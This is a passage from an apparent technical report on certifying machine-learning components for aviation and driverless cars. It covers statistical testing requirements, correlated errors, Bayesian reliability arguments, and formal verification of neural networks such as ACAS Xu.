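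Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a higher miss rate, 0.19. According to Pai, they required five detections instead of six and calculated with the Poisson distribution, with little justification for either choice. Pai notes that they acknowledged the binomial was more precise. The Poisson distribution suits events that are rare over many trials, so it is a poor match for a miss rate near one in five over twelve images. Under the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with five required detections gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. This is twice the allowance and would be acceptable if an aircraft met only one sign per flight. Most of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124 comes from the confirmation rule, since the formula permits about 0.17 when five detections are required.

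Requiring fewer detections also causes more false alarms, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose the network also detects a sign in one out of ten images that contain none, again independently. The six-detection rule would then raise a false alarm in about 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the sequences without a sign, and the five-detection rule in about 4 × 10⁻³, eight times as often. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a "No Entry" sign, and says that the requirements are too optimistic until they cover false detections. EASA asks applicants in its guidance to link performance metrics to the safety assessment, and *AI Safety* (2025), a paper given at the European Rotorcraft Forum, does so by linking the metrics of a binary classifier to its failure modes. The sign detector would then need one limit for missed signs and another for false alarms, each traced to its own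 failure condition.

### From the true miss rate to the measured one

The limit of 0.124 applies to the true miss rate, the one a team would find if it could test the model on every image the aircraft will ever see. The team can only measure the miss rate on a finite test set, whose images may be easier than those the aircraft will see. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and uses part of the 0.024 difference to allow for statistical error.

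How much of it to use is a choice. Pai introduces a margin factor of 0.5, so that the tolerance ε, the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate, is half of 0.024, or 0.012. The factor is selected, with no derivation behind it. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent samples, then gives the number N of test images that keeps the error within the tolerance except with a small probability δ:

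N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, N is 26,393. If the team tests on 26,393 independent images from the right distribution and measures a miss rate of 0.1, it can have 99.9 per cent confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.112. At 0.112, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per sign, half the allowance. The unused half of the 0.024 is left for errors the statistics do not cover.

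The number of images needed is inversely proportional to ε². Using the whole 0.024 would need only about 6,600 images, while halving the tolerance to 0.006 would need more than 105,000. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, since it holds for any distribution of bounded errors. Pai mentions the normal approximation as a less demanding alternative, which would reduce the 26,393 images to about 6,800 for a miss rate near 0.1.

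Pai chose δ = 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two need not match, because the objective is a failure probability and δ sets a confidence level. Engineers could reasonably require 99.9 per cent confidence that a system meets a very loose objective, or 95 per cent confidence that it meets a strict one.

The requirement also has to cover every cause of a miss. Pai counts errors on blurred or disturbed images as part of the same 0.124 and proposes giving them a share of it, but leaves the question of how to divide it to future work.

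### When the images go wrong together

The aircraft moves about a metre and a half between images, so the twelve images are nearly identical. If the sun is shining straight into the lens in the third image, it probably still is in the ninth. A sign that is dirty or half hidden by a parked vehicle stays that way for the whole 1.2 seconds.

An average miss rate does not show whether the misses are concentrated on particular signs. Suppose one sign in a hundred is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and that the network misses other signs in 9 per cent of images. The overall miss rate is just under 0.1, so the network passes. But it fails to alert the crew at one sign in a hundred, fifty times as often as the fault tree permits. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the National Academies committee, told Frueh that the machine learning community has generally focused on average-case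 accuracy, while the worst case is the concern in safety-critical systems.

Engineers can use the beta-binomial model to calculate the effect of errors that are only partly correlated. It gives each sign its own miss rate, drawn at random around the average, so some signs are harder than others. The more these rates vary, the more strongly errors in images of the same sign are correlated. At a correlation of 0 the model reduces to the binomial formula, and at a correlation of 1 the network gets either all twelve images of a sign right or all twelve wrong.

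| Correlation between errors | Failure per sign at a miss rate of 0.1 | Failure per sign at a miss rate of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Only the case with uncorrelated errors follows Pai's model. The figures for correlated errors, including 8 × 10⁻³, are this report's own calculations and do not appear in the paper. Neither does the correlation of 0.1, which is an illustrative value that nobody has measured on runway signs.

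At a miss rate of 0.1, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the failure probability to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of the allowance. At a correlation of 0.1, the system fails forty times as often as allowed. To meet the allowance at that correlation, the network would have to miss fewer than about 0.9 per cent of the images, compared with 12.4 per cent under independence. With complete correlation, the eleven extra images add nothing, and the network would need a miss rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on a single image.

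The last column of the table helps interpret the 97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. An ImageNet error is a wrong label among a thousand categories, which is a different mistake from missing a sign. But if the sign detector also missed 3 per cent of its images, then with two signs in a four-hour flight it would miss about 8 × 10⁻⁹ signs per flight hour if its errors were independent, and 0.015 if they were completely correlated. These rates are about eight times and fifteen million times the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Pappas and his committee are right that a gap exists, but the accuracy figure alone does not determine its size even to within a factor of a million.

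### What the requirement leaves to be tested

Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false. Successive images come from the same scene, and the network keeps no memory and gives the same answer to the same input, so the correlation between images carries over to its answers. Pai uses the binomial model only to set requirements. When the team later verifies that the component meets them, it must use correlated data and may not use the binomial formula to infer results for signs from results for images.

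This is a sensible division of labour, and engineers often set a budget with a simple model and then test the real thing. But Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction. Pai reasons that random behaviour lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a component that at least matches the requirements derived from random behaviour will also meet the objective. If the requirement is the one on images, the network that always misses faded signs is a counterexample, because it scores better than 0.1 and fails the objective badly. The argument holds if the component must also meet the requirement for whole signs, but that requirement restates the objective, so the figure of 0.1 adds nothing to the proof.

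So 0.1 per image is a design target. A development team can use it early on to decide whether a network is worth pursuing, and would drop one that misses the sign in 30 per cent of images. The claim in the safety assessment is the 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which the team has to test on complete sequences, with the confirmation rule running, over many different signs. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by counting failures alone would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

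Correlation affects the test set too. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, and twelve images of one sign provide less evidence than twelve independent images, in the worst case only as much as one. A team that fills its test set with video from a few airports might have 26,393 images but only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones would provide. To be certain of the stated confidence, it would need one image from each of 26,393 separate approaches.

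A smaller collection of complete sequences can still expose the problem. Suppose the team records 2,200 approaches to different signs with twelve images each, about the same number of images as before, and the network misses 10 per cent of the images. If the errors are independent, the team should expect about 0.1 sequences with seven or more misses. With a correlation of 0.1, it should expect about 18. The test is too small to establish a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, because a network exactly at that limit would average 0.4 failures in 2,200 approaches, but it can quickly rule out a network whose misses cluster this strongly.

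Pai also sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for sequences. This is the average number of misses expected in twelve images plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve, and in practice it permits two misses per sequence. A network with independent errors and a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed this ratio at about one sign in nine, so as a limit on each approach it is too strict for the network it was written for. It works better as a signal during testing. Signs at which the network misses three or more images deserve a closer look, and if the same signs keep turning up, the team has found a group of inputs on which the network does worse than its average.

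## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

The runway-sign system is allowed to fail to confirm at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the signs it passes. A team can show that it stays within this limit by running approaches to signs and counting the failures.

Suppose that each approach fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n approaches in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The team chooses n so that a system at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run:

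(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A run of n trials without a failure supports a failure probability of at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. For the sign system, n is about 15,000, which corresponds to 30,000 flight hours at Pai's rate of two signs per four-hour flight.

Failures during the test, or a higher confidence level, make it longer:

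| Failures seen | Approaches needed at 95 per cent confidence | At 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 | 33,200 |
| 2 | 31,500 | 42,000 |

The team has to set the test plan before testing begins. If a failure occurs on approach 9,000, the team can't start again and report only the second run. If it retrains the network, the count goes back to zero because the retrained network is a new component.

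A system that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. A system with half the permitted failure rate has a 22 per cent chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. To have a good chance of passing, a component needs a failure rate several times lower than the limit.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

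For the aviation objective of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, the same formula gives three billion hours of testing, which would take 342 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight program with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. If the program just met that target, one copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and ten thousand copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

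Developers might instead repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the target after testers removed 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

How much redundancy lowers a system's failure rate depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If they don't, the rate could be as high as 10⁻². Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent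 programs would have. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a team has to observe the voting system for as long as it would have to observe a single program. The same problem arises with two neural networks trained on the same images.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement to a failure rate that testing can demonstrate, roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour or higher, or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. They liked neither option, but they made an exception for very slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes only about 1.3 years.

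*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treat a probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. An even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free running. By the same reasoning, even if a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the eleventh has only a 92 per cent chance of success.

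They propose designing the surrounding system so that no complex software has to meet an extreme reliability target, for example by putting the critical functions into separate, simple units. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, which never allowed assessors to assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but in their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they said they had never proposed one, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but this raised doubts about the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is usually a person labelling images. If labellers make one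 mistake in a thousand, the team can't measure a failure rate of one in ten thousand without checking every disagreement between the detector and the labels by hand.

### Counting what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from simulation results or from a simple safety monitor that they have verified by conventional means. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without claiming more than they can defend.

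Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full probability distribution over every possible failure rate. When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the shape that the analyst happened to choose. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only two statements:

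- The failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, with probability θ.
- The failure rate is certainly not below some floor, set by causes such as a burst tyre.

Infinitely many distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the rate is below the required limit p. It turns out to put all the belief on two values. If the test produces no failures, these are ε itself and a value just above p, and after n trials the confidence in the claim is

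θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The next table applies the formula to the sign system and to road deaths, with a limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In each case, the assumed goal is a hundred times stricter than the limit.

| Prior confidence θ that the goal is met | Clean sign approaches for 95 per cent confidence | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
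| 0.1 | 26,000 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 14,900 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 7,900 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 3,800 | 69 million |

Someone who, before testing, gives the system even odds of meeting its goal needs about as much testing as under the 3/n rule. Strong prior confidence cuts the amount of testing needed by three quarters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for driverless cars to a feasible level.

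The 95 per cent here is a degree of belief about one system, whereas under the 3/n rule it is how often the procedure gives a correct bound. That belief is only as well justified as θ. If a team claims θ = 0.9 when its evidence justifies 0.5, then after 3,800 failure-free approaches it will report 95 per cent when it should report 68.

The formula applies only when the limit p is above the goal ε. If an assessor's prior knowledge concerns a rate of 10⁻⁵, the conservative confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹ is zero, however long the test. The method can therefore shorten a feasible test, but it doesn't overcome the objections of 1993, because evidence about moderate failure rates still can't support a claim about extremely low ones.

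A single failure can also undo the benefit. For the sign system with θ = 0.9 and a floor of 10⁻⁹, one failure in 3,800 approaches drops the conservative confidence from 95 per cent to below 0.01 per cent. The worst case now puts the good value at the floor, where a failure is almost impossible, so seeing one is overwhelming evidence for the bad value. Getting back to 95 per cent would take about 65,000 approaches in total, without another failure, compared with 23,700 under the classical rule. A developer of a learned component should expect some failures, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that driverless-car software, unlike a simple reactor protection program, cannot be presumed free of faults.

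Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case distribution depends on which quantity is being estimated, so a distribution that is conservative for a bound on the failure rate may be optimistic for the expected rate. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, therefore works out the worst case separately for the probability that a system will run without failure in future.

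Poor records cause a related problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that an assessor who has only a coarse log, which counts failures without recording their type, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use it conservatively. The paper considers a monitor in a driverless car that allows or overrides each proposed manoeuvre. A detailed log might show that the monitor made two needless interventions and missed two necessary ones in 50,000 decisions, while a coarse log would show only four failures. Recording the type of every failure takes little effort compared with repeating the test.

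### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble service. The operational profile is the distribution that describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a failure estimate for a classifier around it. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and calculate

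λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the chance that the model gets an input from that cell wrong, and λ is the overall probability of misclassification.

They first choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They then estimate each Opᵢ by fitting a smooth density to data collected in operation, and each failure rate λᵢ by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting the model's errors. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they set λᵢ to 1. Many cells contain no data, so their correct labels are unknown. For those, they choose a label by a vote among the model's own answers.

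The first test uses points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. A simple average over the cells gives a misclassification probability of 0.30 per cent. Weighting by the operational profile raises it to 0.49 per cent, because the inputs that the model tends to misclassify are also common ones.

The model's error rate on held-out test points was 1.8 per cent, nearly four times the estimate. In a second example with sparser data, the test error was 8.0 per cent and the estimate 0.83 per cent. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models are robust to small disturbances, but the method assumes that the data represent operation, and under that assumption the test error estimates the same probability directly. Part of the gap probably arises because the model's own votes label the empty cells, so a model that is consistently wrong in a cell scores well there.

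The published upper bound is also very tight, at 0.4899 per cent with 97.5 per cent confidence. The published variance gives this bound only if it is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is 0.88 per cent.

In this form the method is impractical for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in that smaller space, and test only a random sample of cells around images they have collected. The calculation then counts only the uncertainty from sampling the cells, and ignores the error in the estimated profile and in each cell's failure rate. Inputs unlike any of the collected images have no weight in the estimate.

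Dong and colleagues tried this version on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage, and on a real wheeled robot that read five kinds of traffic sign. In both cases the estimates settled as they sampled more cells. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training set, lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. On the wheeled robot it reduced average precision, a standard detection score, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can make the system less reliable overall. The method is a good way to compare two versions of a model, which is how they mostly use it, but it gives weaker evidence for an absolute failure rate than a clean test of the same size.

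### Separate estimates for separate conditions

Engineers can divide the operational design domain more coarsely, into conditions that people recognise. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) does this for components running in shadow mode, in which a model processes live data but has no control over the vehicle. Each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, is a situation with its own failure rate. The method counts successes and failures in each situation and measures uncertainty as 2/(n + 2) after n observations. When it is unclear which situation applies, the method splits the observation between the possible ones, for example counting 0.8 of a failure towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather.

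In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true values over 5,000 cycles, more slowly for the rare situations. Herd and colleagues then tested a standard object detector on 10,000 road images that came with weather and lighting labels. For people, the results were:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
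| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65 per cent | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65 per cent | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58 per cent | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25 per cent | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show the low detection rate in fog. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a shortage of data and suggest more testing in fog or a ban on driving in it. But the existing data are already some evidence that detection is worse in fog. If the 22 people were independent cases, an ordinary 95 per cent interval for the detection rate would run from about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the rate in clear weather. They may not be independent, since several could appear in one photograph.

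The detection rates count a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly ahead, so they don't measure how often the detector fails dangerously. Where data are scarce, the estimates depend on the method's starting assumption. The test set had one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, but the method still gives a detection rate of 33 per cent because it starts by assuming an even chance of detection. Mislabelled conditions also distort the estimates, since clear-day successes recorded as foggy raise the estimated detection rate in fog.

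If the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ has to hold in each of 20 situations, the team needs 15,000 failure-free trials in every one, or 300,000 in total. If it only has to hold on average, 15,000 failure-free trials are enough, divided among the situations in proportion to how often each occurs. However, a system that fails often in fog can then pass.

### What driverless miles can show

Driverless cars are the best-known product whose developers have tried to establish safety by accumulating use. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure bound to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it did no worse, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to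 cover that distance.

In 2020 Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo, the US robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. Waymo reports that it had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. It also reports about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80 per cent fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

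The injury comparisons have reasonable statistical support, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Suppose human drivers would have had 30 serious crashes over that distance and the fleet had 3. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the fleet's expected number is below 7.8, about a quarter of the human figure. The remaining doubts are about the human benchmark, which depends on how many crashes people report and how well the comparison matches the streets the cars use.

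A record of 127 million miles is too short to show that a fleet's death rate is as low as that of human drivers. Even with no deaths, it would support only a bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in the RAND calculation. Showing a rate no higher than the human one would take 275 million miles without a death, which a fleet driving two million miles a week would cover in about two and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles.

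Driving more miles does not account for changes in software or driving conditions. Waymo's total combines results from many software versions and covers only the cities and weather in which its cars have operated. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to such changes by asking the assessor how the failure rates before and after are likely to be related, which again requires evidence other than mileage. They also advise against basing safety claims on a decline in how often human drivers take over from test vehicles.

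Crash statistics describe the whole car. Its pedestrian detector could miss people fairly often while lidar, radar and cautious planning prevented collisions. An engineer who wanted to put that detector in a warehouse truck whose only sensor is a camera could not use the car's crash record to set a braking distance.

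## Margins on the input: how much a measurement may change before the output does

Testing estimates how often a learned component fails on inputs like those it will meet. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that tests would miss. The region is usually one input and everything close to it, such as a photograph of a pedestrian and all the images that differ from it slightly. The certified radius is the largest change to the input for which the model's answer is proven to stay the same. It measures stability, not correctness, so a detector that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post can still have a large certified radius for that image.

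### Dividing the score gap by the steepest slope

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose a photograph x scores 4.1 for "pedestrian" and 1.7 for "background". The gap between the two scores, g(x), is 2.4. The answer stays "pedestrian" as long as the gap is positive.

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply a function can change. For any two inputs x and x′,

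|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. Moving the input by a distance d therefore lowers the gap by at most L · d, and the gap stays positive while d is less than

R = g(x) / L

With L = 6, the radius is 0.4. Every other answer has a larger gap to the top answer, so none can overtake it within that radius if the same L holds for its gap.

L is hard to find. Engineers can use a layer's weights to calculate the most it can stretch a distance, and multiplying these factors over all layers gives a limit for the network. The limit for the gap between two scores is √2 times the network's limit. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a limit of about 1,450 for the gap, which shrinks the radius to 0.0017 even if the true slope never exceeds 6. Developers can train a network to keep the factors small, but this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

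### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a radius without any analysis of the network's layers. The system adds random noise to every input value, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives answer A on a share p_A of the copies, and the runner-up on a share p_B, the radius is

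R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula for R comes from a worst case. Moving the input by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all networks that answer A on a share p_A of the original cloud, A's share falls most for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). These two bounds are equal at d = R, so A stays ahead for any smaller d.

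With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

In practice the system has to estimate the shares by sampling, so the radius comes with a confidence level. If 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, the radius is 0.75 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and 10,000 unanimous copies raise it to only 1.6. At ten images a second, as in the runway-sign example, 10,000 copies per image would require 100,000 runs of the network every second. More noise increases the radius for the same shares, but it also hides what the network is meant to recognise. The guarantee covers the vote, so a system that runs the network once per image does not have it.

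### Following the ranges through the network

The developer gives a verification tool a range for each input and a property that the output must have. The tool then works through the network's arithmetic to try to prove that the property holds for every combination of inputs within those ranges.

A small network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons illustrates the method. One neuron passes on x if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −x. The output is their sum, and the developer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. This bound is loose because it ignores that the two neurons are never active together. The tool therefore splits the input range at zero. In each half one neuron is always zero, so the output is at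 most 1 and the property is proved.

Better tools replace the plain ranges with straight-line limits, which keep track of how neurons depend on the same input. They still have to split cases, and each neuron that could be either active or inactive may double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons can produce more than 10¹⁵. The tool ends with one of three results:

- Verified: the property holds for every input in the ranges.
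- Violated: the tool has found a specific input that breaks the property.
- Timeout: the tool has done neither in the time allowed, which is no evidence either way.

### What the tools can solve in 2026

Researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The main track had 3,373 questions. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network, on a single rented machine.

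The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent. It verified 1,982 properties and found violations of 1,182. Nearly a third of the questions concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without those its share is 91 per cent. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Verified | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
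| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Distance, angles, speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000–262,000 | Sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | Position, heading, two scene variables | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera position or angle | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Vision transformers, small images | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
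| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Every pixel value | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One pixel value up to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters does not predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool resolved every query about VGG-16 but left 77 unresolved for transformers about two thousand times smaller, whose layers combine more kinds of non-linear operation. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed images that a basic method could already verify, so the percentages apply to hard cases and do not measure how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

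### Collision avoidance, from single answers to whole flights

ACAS Xu, the variant of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, has been the standard test of verification tools for almost a decade. Researchers compressed its table of advice by a factor of 1,000 into 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and the output is one of five turn advisories. In the original study, researchers checked the networks against ten properties, one of which requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools completed all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each.

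These properties concern one answer at a time. No network can have a large radius everywhere, because the advice has to change somewhere, for example from "turn left" to "clear of conflict", and the radius is zero at that boundary. Whether a change of advice there is dangerous depends on how the aircraft moves afterwards. A closed-loop analysis includes this movement.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved closed-loop safety for two simplified systems modelled on ACAS X. For ACAS Xu, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the possible starting states after about 12 days of computing.

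In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) then tried to cover all operating conditions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which turned the networks into a finite table of answers, and traced every near collision backwards second by second. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed the advice instantly and that the intruder flew straight. Within a minute they had found near collisions, which they reproduced with the original networks. In one, the system turned an aircraft that was already moving clear back into the intruder's path.

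The proof succeeded for speeds of the aircraft itself between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, taking 32 minutes and covering 3.7 million cases. Another near collision was found at 964 feet per second. This gives designers a safety margin in a quantity they control, but it is little use for drones because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than most drones fly. The margin also applies only to the version that rounds its inputs.

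Bak and Tran repeated the search with random simulations in batches of 1.5 million encounters. Batches averaged 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were also closing vertically. A team that ran a single batch of the second kind would probably have seen none, and could still have correctly claimed a rate below two in a million encounters by the 3/n rule. Unlike that bound, the proof attempt identifies specific conditions in which the system fails.

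Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed the time limit that most closed-loop proofs have. They start from a set of control actions already proved safe for flights of any length, then verify that the network always chooses an action from that set. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, this proved the network safe in some scenarios. In others, it gave a complete list of the regions where the network fails, which developers can use to retrain it or to design a fallback.

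Closed-loop tools handle much smaller networks than the tools that check single answers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between four tools on 12 problems. The competition's vertical collision-avoidance networks have five layers of 20 neurons, and its cruise-control problem covers the five seconds after the car in front slows down.

### From pixels to physical quantities

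The ACAS Xu inputs are quantities that engineers measure, but for a camera the radius is a distance between images, which is hard to use. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Switching one colour of one pixel from dark to full brightness changes the image by a distance of 1, which is inside the radius of 1.16 from the noise example. Brightening the whole image by one of the 255 steps that a camera records changes it by 1.52, which is outside the radius, although nobody would notice. A thin fog that brightened everything by ten steps would change it by 15.

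Fog, glare and camera tilt change many pixels at once in a coordinated way, so the radius does not show how much of each the model tolerates. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) made this objection in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, where they proposed a way to certify learned components in aircraft and tried it on vision-based landing. They accept that pixel noise can represent sensor errors but point out that it misses changes in brightness, saturation and scale.

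Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition start from a physical change. For indoor object recognition, the designers used a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate how much each pixel changes when the camera moves or turns slightly. The tool proved that the answer holds for all images within those pixel ranges in 93 of 100 cases. The movements were only about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. At 85 metres, the detection distance in the runway-sign example, such a turn shifts the view by about 0.4 millimetres. Vibration on a taxiing aircraft would move the camera far more. The pixel ranges also include many images that no camera position could produce, which makes the proof harder than it needs to be.

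The taxiing benchmark puts a second network in front of the controller to generate a camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two variables that stand for changes in the scene. Tools verify the two networks as one, with only four inputs. Each property requires the steering command to stay within a set band around a linear formula in position and heading, and 59 of the 60 properties hold. An engineer could design the rest of the steering around that formula and band. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so testing has to show whether real taxiways look like them.

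Networks that read sensors directly need no generator. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, supplied a benchmark in which networks estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from a series of sensor readings. Some of its questions concern robustness when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others concern whether the estimate stays within an expected range when the readings do. Seven tools answered all 62 questions, and the property being checked holds in 45 of them.

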